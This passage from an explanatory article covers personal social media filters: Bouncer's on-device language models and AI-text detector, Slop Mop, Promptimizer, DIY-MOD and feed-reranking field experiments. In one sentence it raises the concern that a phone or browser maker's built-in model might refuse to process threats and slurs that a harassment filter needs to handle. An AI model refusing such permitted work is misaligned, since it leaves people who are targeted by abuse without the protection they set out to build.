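The iPhone default is harder to establish. Imbue wrote in July 2026 that the iPhone version already used Gemma 4 E2B to sort posts by topic, but the App Store listing does not mention the model or where it runs. Users can check the app's settings.

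In every version, users write their own list of topics, but the model determines which posts count as "arrogance", and Imbue chooses the default model. When Imbue switched the default from Qwen to Gemma, everyone using it got a somewhat different filter, even if their list stayed the same. The new model is probably better. Users who run a downloaded model can keep it for as long as the extension supports it.

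Imbue promises "no data collection" in its store listings and says that Bouncer doesn't collect or store identifying data. Yet the Firefox listing, in a copy from mid-2026, includes "website content" in the data the add-on has to collect. Both statements can be accurate, since a server can classify a post and then discard it, but users have to trust Imbue to do so. Keller's worry about the cousin's photographs applies to this default mode, because Bouncer would send a post from a protected account to Imbue's servers like any other.

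### Fitting a language model into a phone

Memory is the main obstacle to running the model locally. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits. Eight bits make a byte, so a model with 4 billion parameters takes

4 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB.

That is as much memory as many phones have in total, and they need some of it for other tasks. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the parameters take up 2 GB.

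Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the parameters in one block run from −0.8 to 0.7, the 16 values could be spaced 0.1 apart across that range, and the software would store a parameter of 0.234 as 0.2. Each rounding error is small, and a model with billions of parameters still works fairly well, though its answers may get slightly worse. The real total is somewhat above 2 GB because the phone also has to store the scales and needs working memory for the text it is processing.

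The same arithmetic explains why Imbue's default model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, runs in a data centre. It has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it fast for its size. All 26 billion must still be in memory, though, and they take up 13 GB at 4 bits each.

Gemma 4 E2B, the model for phones and laptops, is a 2.58 GB file in Google's version for phones. The browser version takes about 2.0 GB, judging by the copy available for download from eyeV's *Skyle AI models*. The "2B" stands for roughly 2 billion "effective" parameters, but the file contains considerably more. The larger E4B model has about 8 billion in total, according to johnoreilly.dev's *Shrinking a coach onto a phone*. The programmer Simon Willison tried E2B on an iPhone and found it "both fast and genuinely useful" (*Google AI Edge Gallery*, 2026), though he was judging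 it for general use, not filtering.

In July 2026 Imbue wanted to add a second task, detecting text written by AI. Its best detector was built on Qwen 3 4B. iPhone users would have had to download that model as well as Gemma, more than 4.5 GB in total, and the two would not have fit in memory together. Imbue's *Bouncer 2.0* (2026) describes how the company instead used Gemma for both tasks with the help of an adapter.

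An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves while leaving the model's own parameters untouched. Imbue used a common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. To adjust a matrix *W*, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

Suppose *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 4 million numbers. If *B* has 2,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 2,000 columns, together they contain 32,000 numbers, under 1% as many as *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Imbue's adapter is 10 MB, about 0.4% the size of the Gemma file.

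When Bouncer checks a post against the user's topics, it has Gemma write out an answer with the adapter off. When it checks whether AI wrote the post, it switches the adapter on and, without generating any text, passes the hidden state of the post's last token to a small final layer that returns a category. The hidden state is a long list of numbers in which the model has encoded the text up to that point. Google's ready-made Gemma file for the iPhone did not give access to it, so Imbue modified Google's conversion software and exported the model again with the same parameters.

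AI-text detection saves a lot of time by skipping text generation. Imbue reports an average of 120 milliseconds per post on an iPhone 18. Topic filtering is bound to be slower, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time. Google measured Gemma 4 E2B on the previous year's iPhone 17 Pro at 0.3 seconds before the first token and 56 tokens per second after that. At those speeds, a 25-token verdict and reason would take about three-quarters of a second. Checking a hundred posts would keep the phone's graphics chip busy for 75 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for AI-text detection alone.

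To reduce computation, Imbue has the phone process the instructions and the user's topics once and reuse the result, since they are the same for every post (prefix caching). The software also restricts the model to answers in the expected format (constrained decoding), which prevents unnecessary text. Even so, a Bouncer developer said at launch that battery life was the biggest problem on phones, in a Hacker News discussion that the website frontpage copied. Imbue has not published battery measurements.

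### Running the model in a browser

In a desktop browser, Bouncer's local models run through WebGPU, a browser feature that lets websites and extensions use the computer's graphics chip. The extension itself is under 8 MB. The model downloads separately the first time, and the browser then stores it.

*Browser-Native LLM Inference* (2026), a guide for engineers from tianpan.co, warns that after the download a model can take another 3 to 10 seconds to start on first use, and that a browser short of space may delete the stored model, so the user has to download it again. Speed also depends on the computer. Imbue said at launch that it was optimising its software so that an M4, a recent Apple laptop chip, could keep up with scrolling, and described the speed on older machines as "not great". *Llamas on the Web*, by Levine, Sharma and colleagues, presents a more efficient way to run language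 models through WebGPU and also lists limited memory and the variety of hardware as the main difficulties.

Phone browsers are a worse place to run the model. A programmer tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than Bouncer's, and published the results in June 2026 as *WebGPU feature detection was not enough to run small LLMs on phones*. Every browser in the test reported that it supported WebGPU and had enough capacity for the model, but Safari on an iPhone 11 Pro Max reloaded the page while the model was generating text. That phone dates from 2019, and newer ones have more memory, but a filter is not much use if it sometimes makes the feed reload. An app can manage the phone's memory more directly than a web page can, so it is safer to run a model of this size in an app.

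A filter with one fixed purpose can be much smaller. The design document for *Toxic Content Filter*, a planned extension that would never send posts off the computer, proposes a compact toxicity classifier that needs only the CPU. All open tabs would share one copy of the model. The filter would collapse any post that scored above the user's threshold and show the score with a button to reveal the text. This handles false positives better than making the post fade away. Toxicity classifiers of this size have run in browsers for years. In *Part 1*, a Google tutorial, Nalpas (2024) shows one giving "I hate your garden, and I will kill your plants" a threat score of 0.82. But such a model can detect only the categories it was trained on, so users can't ask it to remove posts about cryptocurrency, let alone arrogance. Bouncer needs gigabytes because it is flexible enough to take such requests.

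### Models that come with the phone or browser

The download would be unnecessary if the device already had a suitable model, and many devices now do. Apple's Foundation Models framework lets iPhone apps use Apple's own language model, and ML Kit's Prompt API lets Android apps use a model already on the device (johnoreilly.dev). Google's Gemini Nano ships inside Chrome and on Pixel phones, according to *Running Gemma 4 on Your iPhone* (Hoeijmakers, 2026). Chrome runs it with LiteRT-LM (Google, *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*), and Imbue uses a modified version of LiteRT-LM to run Gemma on the iPhone.

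A built-in model would suit a small developer well because the extension or app could stay at a few megabytes, ten filters could share one model, and nobody would pay for servers. But the phone or browser maker decides how to train the model, when to replace it, and what it will refuse to process. A refusal policy could be a serious problem for a harassment filter, which routinely has to pass threats and slurs to the model.

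Developers can still supply their own model. Google announced in *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* that it had extended LiteRT-LM from Android to iPhone apps and web pages. For now, developers can choose a model they control, which requires a large download, or one that Apple or Google controls, which starts instantly. Using Chrome's built-in model for a filter would add to the power Google already has over extensions, which it used to retire the full version of uBlock Origin.

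### Getting around X's iPhone app

Most people read social media on a phone, in the platform's own app. Apple's iOS isolates apps from one another, so no browser extension or other app can remove a post from X's app.

Imbue therefore offers a separate iPhone app, *Bouncer*, which the user opens instead of X. The App Store lists it as a free 15.5 MB program that requires iOS 18 or later. Imbue does not explain in the listing how the app obtains the feed. The app probably loads X's website in a built-in browser window, since iOS lets an app display a website and run its own code on the page. The filter could then work much as it does in Chrome. Some researchers have instead tried intercepting the traffic between a platform's app and its servers.

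The separate app works only if people remember to use it. If a notification or a link opens X's own app, the user returns to the unfiltered feed. The method also depends on the platform offering a usable website, and on Apple, which reviews every app in its store and can remove any of them. The browser version needs similar permission from Google or Mozilla, but a determined user can install it from the source code, while iPhone owners have no equally simple way around the store.

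### Detecting posts written by AI

Many Bouncer users entered "AI slop" or "AI written" as a topic, but this didn't work well. A model can tell from a post's text that it is about cryptocurrency, but a competently written paragraph may contain no sign of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Models not trained for the task tend to rely on supposed signs of AI writing, such as dashes. Imbue cites earlier benchmarks in which this approach did barely better than guessing, especially with small models, so it trained a dedicated detector.

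The company started with 28,000 human-written texts from Amazon and Yelp reviews, Reddit, Twitter, news articles and a collection of educational web pages. It then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.3 edit these texts, for example to make them more concise, and afterward write new ones on similar subjects. The data set contained equal shares of human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing.

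| Test | Hosted detector (Qwen 3 4B) | On-device detector (Gemma 4 E2B with adapter) |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 99.8% correct | 99.6% correct |
| Human, AI-edited or AI-generated | 91.7% correct | 88.2% correct |
| RAID, an outside benchmark | 96.4% correct, with 0.10% false positives | No result given |

When each text is either purely human or purely AI, moving the detector onto the phone only raises its mistakes from two to about four per 1,000 texts. With edited texts included, mistakes rise from 83 per 1,000 to 118. Imbue considers this loss of accuracy acceptable in exchange for keeping the text on the phone, and for most readers it probably is.

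Imbue's own test is fairly easy, because the same three AI models wrote the training and test texts. RAID is more informative because it includes passages by models the detector was not trained on, and the detector still did well. Its false positive rate of 0.10% is low enough to keep a filter useful even where AI writing is rare. But RAID consists largely of passages such as news stories, recipes and encyclopedia entries. Posts on X are often a sentence or two, which gives any detector less evidence. Imbue trained on some tweets but does not report results for them separately. rasbt's *ai-text-detector-distilbert-lora*, which documents a similar tool, warns that short or partly AI-assisted text may be harder to classify and that nobody should treat the score as proof.

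AI-edited text is also difficult because people disagree about whether it belongs in the feed at all. Someone writing in a second language may ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of an opinion that is entirely their own. Imbue wants its detector to catch mixed posts, and most of the detector's errors are in this category. Lightly edited text was also among the hardest to classify for *greyscope qwen3.5 4b*, another detector of about the same size. Its default threshold is set to keep false accusations to around 1%, including for non-native English. A reader who only wants to avoid machine-written spam would do better with a filter that leaves edited posts alone.

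How much AI-generated content there is to filter depends on the platform and the length of the post. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam, browsing data suggests* describes an analysis by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, of about a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past over two months. Pangram classified 13.8% of them as AI-generated. Among posts longer than 250 words, the share was 41% on LinkedIn and 29% on X, according to *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. These figures come from people who had installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. They also exclude posts shorter than 50 words, so the rate among ordinary short posts on X could be quite different.

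Bouncer can't yet detect AI-generated images on the device because its detector uses a 7-billion-parameter version of the image model DINOv3, which Imbue considers too large for consumer hardware. Imbue trained the detector on pictures it had cropped, blurred and compressed, because images go through these changes as people repost them. The company may build a smaller version. Until then, anyone who wants this feature has to let Imbue's servers check the pictures, even if they run the text filter on their own phone.

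### Does hiding posts retrain X's own algorithm?

Imbue also claims that Bouncer changes which posts X sends. X ranks posts partly by what a person has responded to before. If Bouncer hides posts about politics, the user stops liking, replying to and pausing over them, so X should gradually send fewer. In the Chrome listing, Imbue promises that this will "heal" a feed "within hours", while in the announcement it says a day or two. On Hacker News, the company wrote only that this had happened "for some of us".

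If the claim is true, it is important, because a filter that influenced which posts X selects would bring in posts the user would otherwise never have received.

The mechanism is plausible, but Imbue has offered only its staff's impressions as evidence, and a user's impression can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the filter. If 20 of the 100 posts in a feed are unwanted, a filter that catches 90% of those and makes no other mistakes hides 18, leaving 2 unwanted posts among 82, or 2.4%. If X has adapted and sends only 10 unwanted posts in every 100, the same filter hides 9, leaving 1 among 91, or 1.1%. Both feeds look clean compared with the original 20%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference between them.

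There are other reasons for doubt. People may install a filter during an election or a scandal, which then fades from the news on its own. They may also make other changes when they decide to clean up their feed, such as unfollowing accounts. It is also unclear what X records when an extension hides a post. The user doesn't linger over the post, but X may treat this as a weak signal, since people scroll past most posts anyway. Pressing X's own "not interested" button gives the company much more information.

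A fair test would count the unwanted posts that X delivers, before Bouncer removes any. Bouncer already classifies every post that arrives, so it could do the counting. Imbue could recruit volunteers, have them write their topics, and randomly assign half of them to a version that classifies posts but hides nothing. The model and the topics would have to stay the same throughout. If the share of matching posts delivered by X fell further over two weeks in the group with hiding switched on, the claim would have good support. Imbue could then switch off hiding for everyone to see how long the difference lasted, since a difference that vanished within a day would not justify the word "healing".

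### Slop Mop: a hosted filter for LinkedIn

Slop Mop is an open-source Chrome extension for LinkedIn. Tom Frazier, an AI enthusiast, was able to build it alone by using a model on someone else's server, and he released it on September 22, 2026. LinkedIn had recently begun blocking automated comments, stopping billions of attempts, and had added a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*. LinkedIn decides what to do with those reports, whereas Slop Mop immediately marks or hides the post for its user.

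Frazier avoided the authorship problem by having Slop Mop look for nine patterns of bad writing, drawn from research by Graphite Growth, a marketing consultancy. They include inflated vocabulary, forced life lessons, empty praise, bait for comments and a single line followed by a lot of white space. Signs of a personal voice or practical value lower a post's slop score. A tedious post therefore counts as slop whether a person or a machine wrote it, as Sun Media's *「Slop Mop」開源擴充功能問世 助領英用戶過濾低品質內容* (2026) explains. This seems sensible, since readers mostly object to the tedium. But it replaces a question of fact with one of taste, and Frazier picked the patterns, not the reader. Plenty of sincere people on LinkedIn write in single-line paragraphs.

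The extension sends posts to Jev, a model that the start-up TypeSafe AI had released a week earlier. A program sends Jev some data and a set of questions, and Jev returns a choice, a score or a probability for each question rather than written text, as described in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). This suits a checklist like Frazier's, because one request can contain several questions about the same post. TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. If that held for LinkedIn posts, a user who hid every post with a probability above 80% could expect at most one in five of the hidden posts to be a mistake. Frazier would have to test Jev on LinkedIn posts to know whether it does.

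Slop Mop needs no account or large download, and it would run as well on an old laptop as on a new one. Frazier pays for every request and, to keep the bill down, limits each installation to 250 analysed posts per day. Frazier expects this to cost about half a cent per user per day, or $0.00002 per post. With as many users as Bouncer has in Chrome, the total would be around $50 a day, or $18,000 a year, for a free tool with no income. Frazier is willing to pay for now, partly to build a data set and learn how to tune the model.

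An arrangement like this lasts only as long as Frazier is willing to continue it and TypeSafe's prices stay low enough. Imbue has more money but is in a similar position with its hosted default, since each new user adds to its costs. On-device inference uses the user's hardware and battery instead, so the developer's bill no longer grows with every post a user scrolls past.

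## Promptimizer and DIY-MOD: how people tell a filter what they do not want to see

Bouncer's users have to put what annoys them into words. Most people recognise an unwanted post as soon as they see it, but struggle to write a rule that would catch it without also catching similar posts they don't mind. In *Promptimizer* (2025), Wang, Yurechko and Zhang describe a YouTuber who tried a tool for building comment filters. He thought he knew what he wanted to catch, but after sorting some comments by hand, he realised that "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences".

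*Social Media Feed Elicitation* calls this problem the "articulation gap" and connects it with two findings from psychology. People believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step, and they plan for the ideal case while overlooking what could go wrong. Someone who asks for "funny posts" has probably not considered how much sarcasm to allow.

### Word lists, sliders, examples and instructions

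Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), some years before filters like Bouncer appeared. Each participant tried four controls on a mock feed of 30 tweets: a word filter, an on/off switch for "toxicity", a slider for how toxic a post could be, and a slider for how much toxic content to remove.

Participants understood the word filter immediately, but it ignores context. One Australian participant pointed out that a word many people find obscene is often friendly in Australia. Another participant said he could invent 20 or 30 ways to write a blocked word. A word filter also makes people type out the language they want to avoid, and one woman felt very uncomfortable entering a racial slur.

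Sliders take less work, but participants didn't know what "toxicity" meant or how one level differed from the next. One man saw two insulting posts and couldn't tell why the system treated one as worse. Labels also affect how people react to a slider. In 2021 Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool for filtering voice chat in games, which let players choose how much misogyny or aggression they wanted to hear. Many people were appalled. Twitch's similar slider, where users choose how much to filter out, caused no such outcry.

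Labelling examples suits people who can't state a rule, since they only have to say yes or no to each post. But finding enough posts worth labelling is difficult. Wang and colleagues cite research in which hate speech made up under 2% of posts on Twitter, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than two examples on average. Users also can't read a rule in a classifier trained on labels, and they can correct it only by labelling more posts.

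Written instructions to a language model are easy to start with and easy to read, but harder to refine. In earlier research, people who built chatbots this way often solved about 80% of the problems and then got stuck.

| Method | What the person does | Main weakness | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Types words to block | Ignores context and misses new spellings | Add or remove a word |
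| Toxicity slider | Picks a level | Someone else defines toxicity | Move the slider, which affects every post |
| Labelled examples | Marks posts as wanted or unwanted | Unwanted posts may be rare, and the rule stays hidden | Label more posts |
| Written instruction | Describes unwanted posts | People forget borderline cases | Rewrite the text, which may cause new mistakes |

A language model can also help by interviewing the user. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* tested this with 400 people, though for building feeds, which differs slightly from hiding posts. Everyone first described a feed they wanted. Half then answered a model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post, while the other half read similar advice and wrote a second description. The system then built two feeds for each person from 20,000 Bluesky posts, one based on the first description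 and the other on the interview or second description. In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and 23% had no preference. The group that read the advice was split almost evenly between its two feeds.

This is good evidence that the interview helped, but it may not have done so by helping people understand their own wishes. After each interview, the model wrote a long specification. In one example, it turned a two-sentence request for unbiased news into about a page of detailed scoring rules. The extra detail could explain some of the improvement. Having the model expand the first description without asking any questions would have tested whether detail alone helped.

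### How Promptimizer edits an instruction

Promptimizer combines labels with written instructions. Its developers built it into Puffin, a tool that helps YouTube creators sort the comments on their videos. A filter in Puffin consists of a general description, a list of things to catch, a list of things to leave alone, and four examples. Creating and improving one works like this:

1. The creator describes the comments to catch, or pastes in an example, and a language model drafts a fuller description.
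2. Puffin selects 20 comments, preferring those the model is unsure about, and the creator marks each one "catch" or "not catch".
3. Where the model's answer differs from the creator's label, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong. The software then groups similar explanations.
4. For each group, the model proposes small edits. It may add or change a rule about what to catch, or add or change a rule about what to leave alone.
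5. The software tests the edited versions on the comments that the creator has labelled, and keeps the ones that perform best.

At first Puffin applies the best edits itself, and the creator reviews the result. When the creator later finds mistakes in the filter's decisions, Puffin shows several possible edits, with the number of mistakes each would fix and introduce.

Suppose a creator has labelled 40 comments and the current filter gets 30 of them right. One edit fixes six mistakes and introduces one, for a score of 35. Another fixes seven and introduces five, for a score of 32. The first edit scores higher, but the creator may choose the second if it catches threats that the first misses. Scores based on so few labels are also fragile, because one comment in a set of 20 changes the score by five percentage points.

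Puffin finds uncertain comments by classifying each one five times, in batches of five comments whose order it shuffles between runs. If the model labels a comment "catch" three times and "leave" twice, the comment is probably borderline and worth showing to the creator. The filter uses the majority label. If each run were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. In practice, a model that misinterprets a comment is likely to do so in every run, so voting mostly removes random inconsistency.

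Creators can correct a filter in two main ways. If they pick a single mistake, Puffin suggests several reasons they might disagree with the filter, which they can edit, because a rule based on one comment could easily be too narrow. They can also pick a type of failure that Puffin has found across many mistakes, so they don't have to go through upsetting comments one by one.

### What the Promptimizer studies found

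Wang and colleagues first compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, an existing method that rewrites instructions automatically. The 16 participants, mostly graduate students in the United States and Britain, imagined managing a YouTube channel. Half worked on political hate speech and half on comments that shared knowledge of food and culture. The researchers kept the descriptions of both categories vague so that participants had to decide for themselves what counted.

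Each person labelled 200 comments. The system used 20 to create the filter and 80 to simulate the mistakes someone would notice in daily use, which left 100 for the final test. Participants then made three rounds of changes with Promptimizer, while ProTeGi ran three rounds without their help.

All 16 participants preferred Promptimizer, mainly because it gave them control, though they found it fairly demanding. They also thought it had improved their filters more, but in the test its filters classified 63.8% of comments correctly and the automatic ones 63.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Participants may have noticed improvements on the comments they cared about most, or valued the filters more because they had worked on them.

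Neither result is good enough for a filter that deletes things. The researchers chose the comments so that roughly half would fit the description, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The test was difficult, with vague topics and few labels, and Puffin used a GPT-4 model from late 2023. A current model would probably do better, but it would still need information about what a particular person means by "hostility".

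In the second study, ten YouTubers used Puffin for three weeks. Their channels ranged from fewer than 500 subscribers to more than a million. They made 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for comments they wanted to find. One creator, who covers natural disasters, filtered out people pushing conspiracy theories. Others looked for sarcasm, speculation about their love lives, or questions about using a wheelchair. YouTube's own controls, a blocked-word list and a sensitivity setting, could not have done most of this.

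Six of the ten were interested in continuing. Most of the others received so few comments that they could read them all. The creators thought their filters worked well, but the study had no comparison group and did not report error rates. Some failures came from missing context. Puffin had no information about what was in a video, so it couldn't determine whether a comment was relevant. One creator's filter for personal attacks didn't distinguish insults aimed at her from insults exchanged between two commenters.

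The creator writes the rule in Puffin, but classification happens on a web server and OpenAI's model processes the comments. Puffin also goes beyond user-side filtering, because a creator can use it to delete comments for everyone who watches the video, as well as to sort them for private reading. One participant cared most about ease of use when he was only reading comments to work out what to ask his audience, but wanted much more precision for filters that removed them.

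### Why a personal filter cost $20 to $30 a week

Wang and colleagues estimate that Puffin's language model fees averaged $20 to $30 per participant per week, which would be about $1,000 to $1,600 per creator over a year. Slop Mop's cost works out to about 3.5 cents per user per week, though for a much simpler task.

Much of Puffin's cost comes from repetition. It processed each batch of five comments five times, which works out at one request per comment, and it checked for new comments every hour. Testing edited instructions adds more requests. If a creator has labelled 80 comments, each edit takes 80 requests to test, so four edits take 320. To save money, the researchers loaded only each creator's latest 1,000 comments and limited how many edits the system tried. Creators with more than 10,000 comments would have liked to filter them all.

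One of the two cheaper designs the researchers suggest is a cascade, in which a small model handles the easier or less important cases and a large model handles the rest. Suppose the small model costs a twentieth as much per comment, processes every comment, and passes on the 20% it classifies with low confidence. The total would be 5% + 20% = 25% of the original cost, so $25 a week would fall to about $6. The saving depends on how well the small model identifies the comments it is likely to misclassify.

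In distillation, a large model labels many comments and developers train a small classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier then runs without the large model. This suits a filter that rarely changes, but someone has to repeat the training whenever the user changes the rule, and Promptimizer encourages users to change their rules often. Running a general-purpose model on the user's own device, as Bouncer can, also avoids the fees and lets people edit the instruction at any time.

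### DIY-MOD: changing a post instead of hiding it

All the filters described so far mainly act on whole posts, but sometimes a person objects to only part of a post. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* describes Rex, a pseudonym for a man recovering from binge-eating disorder. Pictures of food give him cravings and obsessive thoughts, but his friends post photos of themselves at restaurants, and he wants to see his friends. If he blocked them all, he would lose his social life online.

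The paper's two researchers, from the University of Michigan, built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that alters such posts and currently works on Reddit. Rex would set up his filter in a chat window by typing that he has an eating disorder and that pictures of food are a trigger. If a request is vague, a language model asks questions. When someone uploads a picture of jewellery, for example, the model may ask whether all jewellery is a problem or only certain types. Users then choose how sensitive they are, whether the filter applies to text, images or both, and whether it lasts for a day, a week or indefinitely. Rex chooses high sensitivity, images only, with no end date.

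Reddit usually sends posts in batches of 25. DIY-MOD intercepts each batch before the browser displays it and passes the text and image addresses to a server, where AI models compare every post with the user's filters. The server can return altered text quickly, but images take longer, so the extension shows placeholders and keeps checking until the new versions are ready.

When a post matches a filter, the server chooses from about a dozen changes. It can blur or cover part of an image, remove an object and fill in the background, replace the object with something harmless, or redraw the scene in an Impressionist style. For text, it can blur words, rewrite a passage or put a warning over the whole post.

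Trying every change on every image would be too expensive, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first predicts which three are most likely to suit the user. The server produces all three, using a Google model for the more elaborate changes. GPT-4o then scores each version on how natural it looks, how much of the original meaning it keeps, and how well it should protect this user. It subtracts points for changes in poor taste, such as a cartoon version of a war photograph. The system uses the version with the highest score, which in Rex's case removes the food from the table but keeps the friends.

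The number of requests adds up quickly. If a batch has *N* posts with text and *P* posts with images, of which *T* texts and *I* images match a filter, and the server tries *K* versions of each matching image, the total number of model requests is

*N* + 2*T* + *P* + 2*KI*.

Suppose a batch contains 25 posts with text, 15 of which also have images, and three texts and four images match. With *K* = 3, the server makes 25 + 6 + 15 + 24 = 70 requests. If all 25 posts had images and every text and image matched, it would make 250. The first batch took about 5 to 15 seconds to appear. DIY-MOD hides most later delays by triggering Reddit's request for the next batch when the user is about 40% of the way through the current one.

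Every altered post carries a label saying "Modified by DIY-MOD", and users can click through to the original. The label matters because removing an object from a picture shows something that never happened, and a reader of rewritten text might reply to words the author did not use. The researchers acknowledge that some authors would object to having their posts altered, even if the changes let more people read them.

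### What the DIY-MOD studies found

In the first study, 15 people with strong sensitivities used DIY-MOD for about an hour on their own Reddit feeds. They made filters for phobias and traumatic subjects, but also for television spoilers and student loans. They reported feeling more in control and valued the label on altered posts. Some worried about creating an echo chamber, and one thought it would be unhealthy to control everything they saw. An hour-long session could not test these concerns. Measuring how filters affect political attitudes, for instance, takes much larger experiments.

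Some participants saw no posts that matched their filters during the hour, so the researchers ran a more controlled test. Twelve of the 15 participants saw a feed of 10 to 15 posts chosen to match their sensitivities. Each post appeared in two altered versions, one that DIY-MOD had ranked first and one picked at random from the next four. Participants had an estimated 63% chance of preferring DIY-MOD's first choice for images and a 79% chance for text. Random choice would give 50%, so the system's ranking was fairly good for text and only modestly useful for images.

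Participants often disliked blurring because it made them curious or left them imagining what lay underneath. One person chose a version of a vaccine poster with the needle removed, since the rest of the picture still made sense. Another wanted a random photograph of a hurt animal covered completely but preferred a painted version of a similar picture in a news story she was following, so a fixed setting for each topic could not satisfy her.

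The researchers also checked 150 posts that DIY-MOD had marked as modified. All 75 text posts had changed as intended. Of the 75 images, nine were unchanged or changed in the wrong place, and four had changes that didn't match the user's filter. The other 62 (83%) were changed correctly. The check covered only marked posts, so it could not identify distressing posts that DIY-MOD had missed.

When DIY-MOD can't produce an altered image, it shows the original with a label on top, and some participants used the label as a cue to look away. Others would react too quickly for the label to help. In an earlier interview, a woman with a severe phobia of centipedes described throwing and breaking her phone before she knew what she had seen. Covering the whole image would be safer when the alteration fails.

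Neither study compared altering a post with hiding it, or followed people for longer than a session. It is unknown whether months of altered pictures would help someone like Rex recover or make it easier to avoid the problem. Exposure therapy gave the researchers the idea of showing a weaker version of a trigger, but patients in therapy gradually face stronger versions, while DIY-MOD lets users decide whether to do so.

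### The filter itself can be a secret

DIY-MOD stores filters in the browser by default and does not require an account. According to the paper, only public posts leave the browser, without names or profile information. But the analysis runs on a server, which needs the filters to do it. GPT-4o's scoring also uses the user's description, sensitivity level and chat history. The server's operators and OpenAI could therefore receive Rex's statement that he has an eating disorder.

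Leaving out his name helps, but a server can usually see the internet address a request comes from, and a detailed description may identify someone by itself. Keller's example involved a cousin's private photographs. Here the posts may be public, but the list of things the reader can't bear to see is extremely private, and a harasser who obtained it would know exactly what to send.

The researchers suggest moving parts of the analysis onto the user's device. A local model could compare posts with the filter and cover matching images without revealing anything to a server. More elaborate changes, such as removing food from a photograph, are harder to run locally. Rex might have to share his secret with a server to get a natural-looking picture, or keep it and accept a crude black box over the image.

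### Who should have to do the work?

When Intel showed Bleep in 2021, one Twitter user asked why users should have to do the filtering. Jhaver and colleagues heard similar complaints. One participant was too tired after work to adjust settings, and another said that social media "is supposed to be fun". Two thought platforms should pay users for their effort, since their choices would produce valuable training data. Many others were willing to spend time on filters because they doubted that a platform's general rules could fit their needs.

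Filtering takes the most work for people who receive the most abuse, because they have more to filter and may have to read, label or describe it first. The content creators who used Promptimizer spent about three hours each over three weeks, and had a professional reason to manage their comments. Wang and colleagues expect casual users to find the process too demanding. People with little time or technical skill would get the least protection, and children might get none.

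Luther and colleagues found more enthusiasm among 40 activists in Germany. All of them rated personal moderation as important for comments, and a word filter ranked second among the features they wanted there. They complained about the effort only when discussing places they cared less about, such as the comments on one particular post. This suggests that people under attack will do some work if it helps them. But the activists were imagining a tool, not setting one up, and had been told not to worry about feasibility. Another 18 people completed the first round but not all three, so those who remained may have been unusually interested in the idea.

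Sharing filters would spread the work of writing them. FilterBuddy, a tool for YouTube creators, generates alternative spellings of blocked words and lets people import others' lists. Puffin's users often built nearly identical filters for spam and hate speech, and some asked for templates. Promptimizer's written rules would be easy to share, because people could read a filter before adopting it and change the parts they disagreed with. Bluesky users can already subscribe to labels that other people maintain.

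Sharing filters works less well for private sensitivities. DIY-MOD can export filters as a file, and one participant was keen to give hers to a parent with the same phobia. Others feared that people would judge them by their filters. A support group could publish a general filter for eating disorders that members could use without telling anyone, but someone would still have to maintain the filter.

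Good defaults would help people who never open the settings. For Instagram's short videos, the activists' third choice was a ready-made "Safe Space Mode" with maximum filtering. This mode would protect people from the first day, but it would also hide more acceptable posts than a filter adjusted to one person. Whoever designs the default decides what is hidden for everyone who keeps it, much as in platform moderation, except that users can change it.

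People could also delegate the work to friends or software. One participant in the DIY-MOD interviews has friends on Tumblr who tag posts that might upset her. This relies on the friends' goodwill and shifts the burden to them. An AI interviewer is always available. Participants in the *Social Media Feed Elicitation* study did not find being interviewed significantly more tiring or frustrating than writing a description. The interviewer could draft a filter and ask the user about only the hardest cases.

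These replies reduce the work but don't settle who is responsible for dealing with abuse. A platform could treat filters as a reason to remove less of it. Platforms may also receive fewer reports, because people can't report what they don't see. Three of Jhaver and colleagues' participants felt a duty to look at offensive posts so they could report them. Another, who had received rape threats, did not want threatening posts hidden, because they could be signs of danger offline.

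Jhaver and colleagues, like Luther and colleagues, want platforms to keep removing the worst material for everyone. Jhaver and colleagues expect that platforms might leave up more borderline posts if users had good filters, and regard this as a gain for free speech. People who want to read those posts would benefit, but anyone without a filter would see more insults than before. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the filter is on by default.

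## Field experiments: what happened when browser extensions changed thousands of people's feeds

The studies of Promptimizer and DIY-MOD involved a few dozen people and mainly tested whether the tools did what their users wanted. Testing whether a changed feed also changes the person reading it is harder, because the effects are small and detectable only in large groups. Since 2022, researchers have recruited hundreds or thousands of people at a time to install browser extensions that reorder their feeds or remove posts. The researchers have not needed the platforms' cooperation, although platforms have legal means of stopping such extensions.

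### Changing the feed before it appears

When someone opens X, the page arrives without any posts. Its code then asks X's servers for a batch of about 35, receives them as data and draws them on the screen. Bouncer waits until the posts are on the page and then hides some of them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a practical guide for other researchers, describe a method that works earlier, while the posts are still data:

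1. As the page loads, the extension inserts code that replaces the browser function the page uses to request data.
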